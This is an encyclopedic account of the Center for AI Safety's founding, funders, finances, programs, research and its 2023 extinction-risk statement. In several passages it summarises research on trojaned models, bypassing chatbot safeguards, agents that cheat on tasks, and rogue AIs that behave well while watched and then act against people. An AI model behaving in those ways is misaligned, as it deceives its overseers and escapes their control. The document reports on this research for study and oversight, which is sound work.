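# The founding and early years of the Center for AI Safety

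## Who founded CAIS and who paid for it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that works to reduce the risks artificial intelligence (AI) poses to society, including human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the center, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. It is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts and the law limits how much it can lobby.

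CAIS does research, field-building and advocacy. Its research includes technical papers on the safety of existing AI systems, conceptual papers on risk, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions that researchers use to score and compare models. Field-building is meant to increase the number and output of AI safety researchers. The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* lists computing resources, funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions as field-building. The computing resources are a cluster of processors that outside safety researchers use free of charge. CAIS's advocacy includes the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which it published in May 2023. A legally separate body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the California bill SB 1047 in 2024. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) organization, which may lobby far more than a charity.

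Hendrycks completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in the year CAIS began. He was already known in mainstream machine learning as the main author of the papers that introduced GELU (2016), a mathematical function inside neural networks, and MMLU (2020), a benchmark of exam questions across many subjects. He has cited *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as one of the influences that turned him to safety. From 2023 he also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity. CAIS's 2022 tax return, which Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc* reproduces in part, lists Hendrycks as president, working 40 hours a week for $119,465, and Zhang as an unpaid treasurer working five. Rune Kvist, the third board member, also worked five hours a week unpaid.

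### The idea behind it

Seven months before CAIS existed, Hendrycks had set out a program for the field in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" ("ML" is machine learning). He wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, and it appeared on 28 September 2021. The summary in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*, the organization's list of its papers, presents it as a roadmap with four problems "ready for research":

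- Robustness is the problem of withstanding hazards. A robust model keeps working when its inputs are unlike those it learned from, or when an adversary has altered them to cause a mistake.
- Monitoring is the problem of identifying hazards, for instance by noticing that a model is in unfamiliar territory or contains behavior its developers did not intend.
- Alignment is the problem of steering ML systems, so that they pursue what people want rather than a crude stand-in for it.
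- Systemic safety concerns hazards of deployment. A well-behaved model can still do damage if the institutions and computer systems around it are weak.

If the problems are "ready", in the sense that ordinary machine learning researchers can already work on them, then the field mainly lacks researchers and the money and computing they need. Someone who holds that view has a clear reason to start an organization that recruits and equips researchers.

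Some in the field saw it as less settled. The reviewer who signs as Gavin recalled, in the introduction to a later survey of alignment research, warnings that the subject was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacked agreed problems and methods. Gavin thought the warnings had been right, since the active research agendas had changed within five years. Such changes are a problem for any roadmap, but less so for robustness and monitoring, which machine learning researchers also have other reasons to study.

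### The first year

In its 2022 tax return, CAIS said it was formed in April 2022. Cause IQ's nonprofit database entry, *Center for AI Safety*, gives the same month, but its wording comes from that return, so it does not independently confirm the date.

The return lists three activities for 2022, without dates within the year: a workshop on ML safety, a Trojan Detection Competition and the launch of a fellowship for philosophers. The workshop took place at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which began in late November that year. CAIS reported that the workshop drew over 140 papers and hundreds of attendees. A trojan here is a behavior that someone has planted in a model and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input, so finding one is a monitoring problem in the sense of the 2021 paper. The competition received over 1,200 submissions from 70 teams,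 or about 17 per team, so the number of teams is the better guide to its reach, though neither number measures the quality of the work.

CAIS had five employees at the end of 2022 and had spent $816,760, including about $359,000 on pay for officers and staff and $93,000 on rent and related costs. It reported no lobbying fees. It had taken in eight times what it spent, and nearly all of that money seems to have come from one donor.

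### The FTX money

FTX was a large cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to work on AI risk. FTX began paying CAIS in May 2022, a month after CAIS formed, and had sent it at least $6.5 million by September. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The managers of a bankrupt company must collect what they can for its creditors, and US law lets them recover, or "claw back", some payments the company made before it failed, including gifts. On 25 October 2023, FTX's new management, led by chief executive John J. Ray III, asked the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena against CAIS. The $6.5 million figure comes from that motion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). According to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments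 to Center for AI Safety*, the managers wanted records of all payments, communications and agreements between CAIS and FTX, its affiliates and its former executives.

FTX's managers said they went to court because CAIS "has rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting", as their lawyers put it in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). The lawyers cited a phone call on 22 August and emails between 2 and 6 October. This is one side's version, written to persuade a judge, and a request for documents is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The managers also did not yet have CAIS's yearly totals, because the tax authorities received its 2022 return on 15 November 2023, three weeks after the motion, according to Cause IQ.

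It is unclear whether CAIS repaid some of the money, settled with the bankruptcy estate, or did neither and was not sued in time. The estate had until November 2024 to sue recipients of FTX grants, and it apparently did not ask for longer. A US recipient that the estate had not sued by then was probably safe, unless it had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the deadline for suing.

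The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another AI safety nonprofit, publicly committed in *Funding from FTX* to set its FTX grant aside, and in 2024 it returned the money to the estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called the decision straightforward in its own case because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters ready to replace the funding. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money and were less likely to raise more. On both points, CAIS's position at the end of 2022 was closer to ARC's than to that of those groups. It held $5,896,229 in cash, and a second large funder had just awarded it a grant. But ARC's criteria concern moral obligation and do not settle what CAIS owed legally.

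The 2022 accounts give an idea of how much CAIS depended on FTX. CAIS reported $6,658,500 in contributions that year. Public returns do not name donors, but if that total includes all of FTX's $6.5 million, other donors gave about $158,500. That would leave no room for the $5,160,000 that the second funder, Open Philanthropy, awarded in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists that grant under 2023, and the CAIS balance sheet for the end of 2022 shows no grants still to come in. The Open Philanthropy money therefore probably arrived in 2023.

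### Open Philanthropy and the other donors

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS within a year. Its recommendations directed most of the giving of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
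| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, for general support |

The grants total $12,485,288. Nearly nine-tenths of that was general support, which CAIS could spend as it saw fit. Only the February grant was for specific purposes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models resist deliberate attack) and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, which had ended by the award date.

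The funders' descriptions of CAIS changed as the organization did. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* described a group doing technical research and field-building. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, from the following spring, added advocacy. The second award came a month before the Statement on AI Risk, so Open Philanthropy knew by then that it was supporting an organization with a public agenda.

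An exit grant is a final grant that gives an organization time to replace a funder that is leaving. Neither Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* nor Good Ventures' matching notice of the same title gives a reason for Open Philanthropy's exit. The award came in the same month as FTX's court motion, but the timing alone does not show a connection. Both notices describe the $1,866,559 grant as about one year of operational support, yet CAIS spent $8,134,449 in 2023, and at that rate the grant would have lasted less than three months. "Operational" may have referred to a narrower set of costs, such as core staff.

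The departure mattered because this funder provided 57% of CAIS's revenue in 2023, though CAIS had depended even more on FTX the year before, for nearly all of its funding. Grantable records the 2023 money as two payments from Good Ventures, which match the two awards for general support. The other grants on the list are much smaller. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave about $2.5 million over 2023 and 2024. In 2024, Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as a subaward, the OpenAI Foundation gave $333,333 for safety research, and Manifold for Charity gave $190,000 for work on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models. Cause IQ also lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge. It is hard to tell who was behind some of these gifts, because the Silicon Valley foundation, like Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, which are also on the list, manages accounts from which individual donors direct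 gifts.

The OpenAI grant deserves scrutiny because OpenAI develops the kind of model whose risks CAIS studies. The grant was about 3% of CAIS's revenue for 2024, too little for the organization to depend on.

One aggregator of grant data lists a further $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, but this is unconfirmed, and the total of about $12.5 million leaves it out. So large a sum would be surprising from a funder that had just made an exit grant, and other records also make it doubtful. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another nonprofit profile, gives CAIS's total revenue for 2024 as $10.2 million and says no funder supplied half of it, but $8.5 million would be more than four-fifths. It also puts the largest grant of that year at just over $1.9 million. The statement about funders comes from an AI-written summary, so it is not strong evidence on its own. Good Ventures is missing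 from Grantable's list for 2024, but that doesn't help much, because the grants on the list add up to only $2.3 million and so leave out most of the year's income. An award that Open Philanthropy made in 2024 and paid over several years would also not show up in these checks.

### The accounts, 2022 to 2024

US charities report their finances each year on a tax return, Form 990. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from CAIS's filings. The rounded 2024 figures come from Impala, with its "operating budget" used in place of expenses.

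| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6,660,060 | $816,760 | $5,843,300 |
| 2023 | $16,089,191 | $8,134,449 | $8,538,240 |
| 2024 | about $10.2 million | about $7.2 million | not given |

Spending grew tenfold from the first year to the second, partly because the first year began in April and CAIS was still hiring. Revenue fell by more than a third in 2024, the first full year after the exit grant, but still exceeded expenses by about $3 million. CAIS had evidently found other donors, although the lists of funders identify only a minority of them by amount.

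CAIS's reported net assets for 2023 do not match its other figures. It began the year with $5,843,300. Adding its revenue and subtracting its expenses gives $13,798,042, but it reported $8,538,240, which is $5,259,802 less. Organizations record such differences in Form 990's reconciliation of net assets, which covers changes not counted in revenue or expenses, such as investment losses or corrections to an earlier year's accounts. The gap remains unexplained. The totals do not support linking it to Open Philanthropy's first grant or to the FTX money, although it is close in size to the first and not far below the second.

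CAIS's 2022 return reported $5,843,300 in net assets at the end of the year. Donors had restricted the purpose or timing of all but $1,560 of that money. The $1,560 equals the year's investment income plus its miscellaneous revenue, so CAIS had classed every donated dollar it still held as restricted. It had almost no unrestricted reserves when its first major donor collapsed.

### A donor guide's verdict

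Donors had few sources of outside opinion on CAIS. The pseudonymous writer Larks had published an annual comparison of AI safety charities for years, but the last one came out in December 2021, before CAIS existed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assessed CAIS in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (thezvi, 2024), a guide in which he shared what he had learned about applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had just served as a recommender for the fund, which distributes money on the advice of such reviewers. He treated CAIS and the Action Fund as one entry and rated it "High" for both funding needed and confidence. The first rating meant the organization could probably make good use of more than about $2 million, and the second meant he knew enough to be sure it was at least a good pick.

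His reasons were mostly about advocacy. He said CAIS had played a key role in getting SB 1047 as far as it went, had produced the Statement on AI Risk, and was "punching well above their weight" in that area. He praised the research and field-building in a single sentence. He concluded that it would be "pretty crazy" to leave them short of money. He suggested the Action Fund for donors who cared mainly about policy, and reminded them of the tax consequences.

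Mowshowitz's entry is good evidence that an informed sympathizer thought CAIS's advocacy was effective. It is much weaker evidence about the research and field-building, which were all that Open Philanthropy had described when it made its first and largest grant. Mowshowitz said he had no time to investigate all the promising applications seriously and relied on rules of thumb. He told readers to assume that he had not given enough attention to any organization he didn't already know. He also gave low priority to developing talent, which is much of what CAIS's field-building does, because he expected other funders to cover it. The top confidence rating was not rare, since seven of the fifteen entries in his policy category received it. He did not estimate what CAIS's results had cost, although CAIS had taken in more than $20 million by then.

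## The compute cluster, courses and research

CAIS's main offer to outside researchers was free computing power. By 2023 much safety research concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and few university groups had the processors to work with the biggest ones. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision. Nvidia's A100, a standard processor at the time, held at most 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needed two just to load the model and many more to train it. According to CAIS's *compute cluster* page, the expense and difficulty of running large models kept many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work.

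CAIS opened its cluster in February 2023. It has 256 A100 GPUs, listed as the 80-gigabyte version on the application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, and a dedicated team helps users. Anyone could apply, but CAIS had limited capacity and meant the form primarily for professors. Applicants needed a project in machine learning safety, and CAIS pointed them to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", Hendrycks's 2021 roadmap, for suitable topics. The cluster was thus also a way to steer academics toward that roadmap, although CAIS would consider other subjects if applicants justified them.

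By September 2025, CAIS was taking new outside applications for its compute cluster only from researchers who already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences also supported SafeBench, a CAIS competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks.

### What the usage figures show

CAIS reports on the cluster in the year-in-review newsletter it sends out each December. In Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), it counted around 200 users, 63 projects and 32 papers by November 2023. In the next year's review, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), it reported totals of around 350 researchers, 109 papers and over 4,000 citations. The 77 new papers CAIS counted in 2024 account for the difference between the two paper totals. Papers more than tripled while users grew by three-quarters, which is plausible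 because a paper usually appears months after its experiments.

There is little outside confirmation. WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software, gives a figure of over 200 researchers on an undated marketing page, *Meet Center for AI Safety*, but it probably got that number from CAIS.

CAIS also surveyed its users in 2023. Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said it significantly accelerated their research. CAIS did not give the number of responses, so these percentages may represent only a few labs. Labs that had benefited a lot from the cluster were also more likely to answer, and all of them had a reason to please CAIS because it was giving them free access. Even the labs that could not have done their projects at the same scope might have done smaller versions. For example,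 a lab that used a 70-billion-parameter model might have used a smaller one and still published.

For the same reason, the cluster cannot be credited with all 109 papers. Its users include professors at Berkeley, Stanford and ETH Zurich, some of whom could probably have found processors elsewhere. Other users might have written a different safety paper that needed less computing. Comparing accepted applicants with similar ones whom CAIS turned away would better show the cluster's effect, but CAIS has not reported such a comparison. Neither newsletter gives the cluster's cost, so readers cannot calculate a cost per paper.

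The cluster page's list of supported work also includes several papers that CAIS presents as its own research, among them HarmBench, a standard test of how well models refuse harmful requests. Adding CAIS's research output to the cluster's output therefore counts these papers twice. The list is broad enough to include work on detecting Android malware, which fits the roadmap's category of systemic safety but is not closely related to the extinction risk that CAIS is known for.

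### From a machine learning course to a general one

CAIS first taught people who already knew machine learning. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022) presented a free online course that Hendrycks had spent eight months developing. (Dan H and Oliver Z are the forum names of Hendrycks and Zhang.) The three argued that most existing material assumed a reader unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, and that a course for ordinary machine learning researchers could not assume this. Their course had lectures, readings, and written and programming assignments, like a university course. Four of its seven parts covered the four problems of the 2021 roadmap, and most of the discussion of existential risk came at the end. They left out research areas that had no experimental machine learning component yet.

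Students in ML Safety Scholars, a CAIS summer program for undergraduates, tried out the course in 2022. CAIS then replaced that program with Intro to ML Safety, a version of the course with discussion groups, mentors and a small stipend. Two online cohorts in 2023 included a total of about 100 students, researchers and engineers.

In 2024, CAIS ran an online course for 240 participants. It was based on Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which Taylor & Francis published that December, most of a year later than CAIS had expected. On its *CAIS Field Building* page, CAIS describes the book and course as a non-technical introduction. The 240 participants therefore took a different course from the earlier 100 and needed less preparation. CAIS still runs the general course, and in November 2026 its home page carried the line "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders".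 It also offers an introductory course with the online platform Coursera.

These figures don't include how many people finished or what they did next, and the latter matters most for a program meant to produce researchers.

### The philosophy fellowship

In 2023 CAIS hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. It thought that AI safety, a young field, still needed much of its basic conceptual work, for instance on whether advanced AI would seek power, and that philosophers had the right training to do it.

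The 2023 newsletter credits the fellows with 21 papers. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page gives 18, described as "soon to be published", and is probably the older count. The page's dated news items, which run to October 2023, include nine drafts and four journal articles. Much of the output had therefore not yet passed peer review. Not all of the work built on CAIS's worries about AI. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini published an article arguing that language agents, AI systems that use a language model to plan and act, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Elliott Thornley's "There Are No Coherence Theorems" attacked a common argument that advanced AI would behave as if it were maximizing a single quantity.

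The fellowship is one of the few CAIS programs whose output can be compared with a specific grant. Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,433,000 comes to about $68,000 per paper if 21 papers are counted, or about $80,000 if 18 are. The $68,000 is only a rough upper figure for what this grant spent on each paper, because Open Philanthropy noted that the money also paid for a workshop and competition prizes. The full cost per paper could be higher if CAIS added money from its general funds. The calculation also counts only papers. The fellows started three workshops at philosophy conferences and two books, and Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* that drew over 30 submissions. These projects may do more to interest other philosophers than the fellows' own papers.

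### An attempt to estimate what the programs caused

In July 2023, CAIS published models that estimate how much more safety research would happen with its programs than without them. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the model for student programs.

The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The model converts everyone else into this unit. A professor's year counts as ten scientist's years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth of one. For each participant the model computes

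QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

where *t* is the number of years since the program started. It does this once with the program and once without it, and the difference is the benefit.

In a toy example, ten undergraduates join a program that costs $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. This gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 per million dollars.

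ML Safety Scholars cost $330,000. The model starts with the toy assumption of 1.16 QARYs per student and gets 64, which implies about 55 students at $6,000 each. It then replaces the toy assumptions with more realistic ones, a few at a time:

| After adjusting for | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Chances of a research career | 90 | 270 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 340 | 1,000 |
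| Productivity, leaving AI, and time | 6.4 | 19 |

The last step removes 98% of the benefit, largely because the model discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. Work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much as work done today, and most undergraduates are years away from doing research. The discount is so steep because a research field tends to grow exponentially at first, so early work influences more of what follows, according to the argument for it. People who think the most useful safety work must wait for more advanced models would reject this discount.

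CAIS published an estimate that the summer program produced 19 QARYs per million dollars, compared with 340 for its $2,000 scholarships for students who find a research mentor and 35 for paying a doctoral student to study trojans. CAIS had already dropped the program and expected its successor to do better, but few organizations publish such unflattering estimates of their own work.

The discount rate greatly changes the absolute results but has little effect on the ranking of the student programs. The results are most sensitive to assumptions about relevance, meaning how much more valuable one research topic is than another. Switching between two plausible views of relevance could change the final impact by a factor of a thousand, whereas the best and worst student programs in the comparison differ by a factor of about 70. The inputs came from surveys of practitioners and the judgment of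 CAIS staff, and most were guesses made "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. The models were meant only to support decisions.

Readers questioned the model's inputs. One asked which of them rested on CAIS's own opinions and which on evidence such as feedback surveys, and whether CAIS had changed its programs as a result. Nobody answered in the discussion. Another did not understand how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. The reply was that the model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average, who moves to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100, which small corrections for time and productivity reduce to 84. A reader who had gone through the code then reported that every ability setting in it was equal to one and asked where the factor of ten came from, but also received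 no answer.

The factor affects the verdict on ML Safety Scholars. With researchers of average ability, funding the scientist directly would yield 17 QARYs per million dollars and funding the doctoral student would yield 3.5, both below the summer program's 19.

### Three research results

CAIS's own papers are easier to judge than its field-building, because other researchers can test them. "Representation Engineering" (October 2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a way to read and change a language model's internal activity. The researchers give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or to lie. They record the internal activity for each prompt and find the direction in which it differs. Tracking that direction helps them detect dishonesty, and adding it to the model's activity makes the answers more honest. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark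 of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the best-performing version of the method raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from about 36% to 54%.

The 2023 newsletter called this the first paper to make a model lie or be honest by controlling its internals. That overstates it, since Kenneth Li and colleagues had steered models toward truthful answers in a similar way that June. The approach was still in use in 2025, when CAIS researchers reported that such interventions improved scores on MASK, their benchmark for honesty under pressure. But steering is not dependable. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that its effect varies widely between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

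The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP (March 2024), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An earlier abstract, still on the Center for AI Safety's research list, gives the number as 4,157. The questions serve as a proxy by covering knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, without including the dangerous information itself. Nathaniel Li and colleagues used them to test "unlearning", the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. Their method lowered one model's score on the biology questions from 64% to 31% (guessing would score 25%), and its score on the general exam benchmark MMLU by only about one percentage point.

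WMDP caught on as a measure. In 2025 xAI, the company Hendrycks advised, reported WMDP scores for its Grok 4 model. Grok 4 answered well over 80% of the biology questions correctly, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. Hendrycks and other CAIS researchers had by then helped build a harder virology test, released in April 2025. The unlearning method has held up less well. Later in 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge it had apparently removed. By then CAIS researchers were working on safeguards meant to survive further training by someone trying to remove them.

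In "Safetywashing" (July 2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They reduced dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks to one number per model, which captured about three-quarters of the variation. They then compared that number with the models' scores on each safety benchmark and found that many were closely correlated. For TruthfulQA the correlation was about 0.8, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it bigger and present the result as progress in safety.

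This weakens TruthfulQA as evidence of honesty, but it does not invalidate the representation engineering result, in which the score rose without any increase in the model's size. A high correlation also suggests only that a property may improve without special effort, not that it is unimportant. MASK, which CAIS researchers built the following year, was partly a response to the problem. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest, the kind of separation Ren and colleagues had found missing elsewhere.

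CAIS researchers also helped show in 2023 that the safeguards of leading chatbots were easier to bypass than their developers had hoped. HarmBench came out of this work, and CAIS says the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on it when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Use by government testers is better evidence of value than a count of papers, although this claim also comes from CAIS itself.

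### Where the research went next

On its research list, CAIS labels seven of the twelve technical papers from 2023 and 2024 "robustness", but only one of the eleven from 2025 and 2026. Most of the newer papers present tests. Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) collected very hard questions from more than a thousand contributors, and the Remote Labor Index (October 2025) measures how much paid remote work AI can automate. CheatBench (September 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult.

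Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index are each labeled a "capability benchmark", which is odd for CAIS, whose stated rule is to avoid safety gains that come from making models more capable. CAIS answers that overseers need to know how capable models are. That is reasonable, but developers can also use a hard public test as a target for improving their models.

Other recent papers are about the models themselves. "Utility Engineering" (February 2025) studied the value systems that emerge in AI models. "AI Wellbeing" (April 2026) found that models behave as though some experiences are good or bad for them, but it did not conclude that the models are conscious.

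The conceptual work has moved toward national security. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from destabilizing AI projects, keep dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors and use AI to strengthen their economies and militaries. "AI Deterrence by Betrayal" (May 2026) examined the risk that rivals might turn a country's AI agents against it. The newest fellowship also shifts toward policy, with fellows spending three months studying the institutions and policies that could help societies respond to advanced AI.

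## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The Statement on AI Risk, which CAIS published on 30 May 2023, is a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. They do not say how likely extinction is, how AI would cause it, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it. Journalists immediately noticed most of these gaps, as in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

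The statement's omissions made it easier to sign. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can agree with it, and so can someone who puts the chance at 1%, since even that may seem worth a global effort, though the two might want opposite policies. The statement compares priorities without claiming that the risks are equally large, although the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

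### How CAIS gathered the signatures

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement, which he thought would draw broader agreement than a longer letter. In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. It had over a thousand signatures, including Elon Musk's, but few from the leading AI companies. CAIS asked for much less. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message.

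CAIS says its *Statement on AI Risk* is meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Researchers who worry about extinction have a reason to keep quiet if they believe their colleagues don't share the worry, and a public list of respected names weakens that reason. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. On this account, the statement could work without changing anyone's mind about AI. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

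CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then spread to the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact. The checks mattered because forged names had briefly appeared on the pause letter.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, over 100 of them professors of AI. The signatories fall into three broad groups:

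- **Academics.** Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not.
- **Company leaders.** Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did executives from Microsoft. No leader of Meta did, although a later copy of the list from the Center for AI Safety includes one Meta research scientist.
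- **Other public figures.** They include Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, the philosopher Peter Singer and the musician Grimes.

Some signatories had ties to CAIS, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation was its largest funder, and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of Hendrycks's co-authors on the 2021 roadmap.

CAIS sorts the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which makes the role of industry hard to see. Hassabis and Amodei are listed as scientists, for example, and Altman as a notable figure. Of the fifty people at the top of the page, twenty worked for companies that build AI. Twelve of them were among the thirty listed as scientists, and eight were among the other twenty.

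### The longer argument

In June, CAIS published a fuller case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a paper for general readers that groups the risks by cause.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Examples | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Engineered pandemics, propaganda, mass surveillance | Biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
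| AI race | Competitive pressure | Automated warfare, companies putting profit before safety | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Leaked or stolen models, suppressed safety concerns | Audits, several layers of defense, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | Flawed goals, power-seeking, deception | Research on controlling AI systems |

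The argument about pandemics is fairly typical. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. That number could grow enormously, because the cost of making custom genes halves roughly every 15 months and an AI assistant could supply much of the missing expertise. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people capable of creating one. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours.

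Proportionality is a strong assumption, because people who gain the ability through AI may be more or less likely than today's trained biologists to want to use it or to manage the laboratory work. The 2022 researchers designed their molecules on a computer and did not make them. A pandemic that killed billions of people would also fall short of extinction.

Much of the paper has the same gap, since mass unemployment or censorship could be disastrous without threatening everyone's survival. The section on rogue AIs describes the most direct route to extinction. An AI with a flawed goal might find power useful for achieving it, behave well while people could still stop it, and then act when they could not. Hendrycks and colleagues say they start by asking what could go wrong, and that some of their scenarios are more likely than others or rule each other out. They give the mechanisms and policies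 that the one-sentence statement lacks, but do not estimate how likely extinction is.

### How governments responded

CAIS claimed in its year in review that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK", though the evidence for this is much better for the UK than for the US.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). A week later he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering" (McGrath, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*, 2023). In an October speech, he quoted the statement in full and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech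 on AI*, 2023). He then announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He also called loss of control the most unlikely of the risks, said nobody needed to lose sleep over it, and declined to "rush to regulate".

A reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether President Biden agreed with the experts, and she did not say. According to the transcript by Rev (2023), she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time, said its risks had to be mitigated before its opportunities could be seized, and added that companies must make sure products are safe before release. CAIS quoted part of this answer as evidence of the statement's effect. But an official had already used the same line about seizing opportunities on 4 May, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), and Biden had described the same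 duty for companies a month before that, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden* (2023). Jean-Pierre also described the statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the pause letter but not this statement, so she may not have read the statement.

The next day John Kirby, a National Security Council spokesman, answered a similar question. In The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he said that the administration had taken AI's promise and challenges seriously since it came into office and was "taking this extremely seriously", but he did not mention extinction.

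Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the full statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. She used it to introduce a call for a global scientific panel on AI, modeled on the one for climate change (European Commission, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She also urged lawmakers to quickly adopt the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before the statement.

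### Did it make extinction risk respectable?

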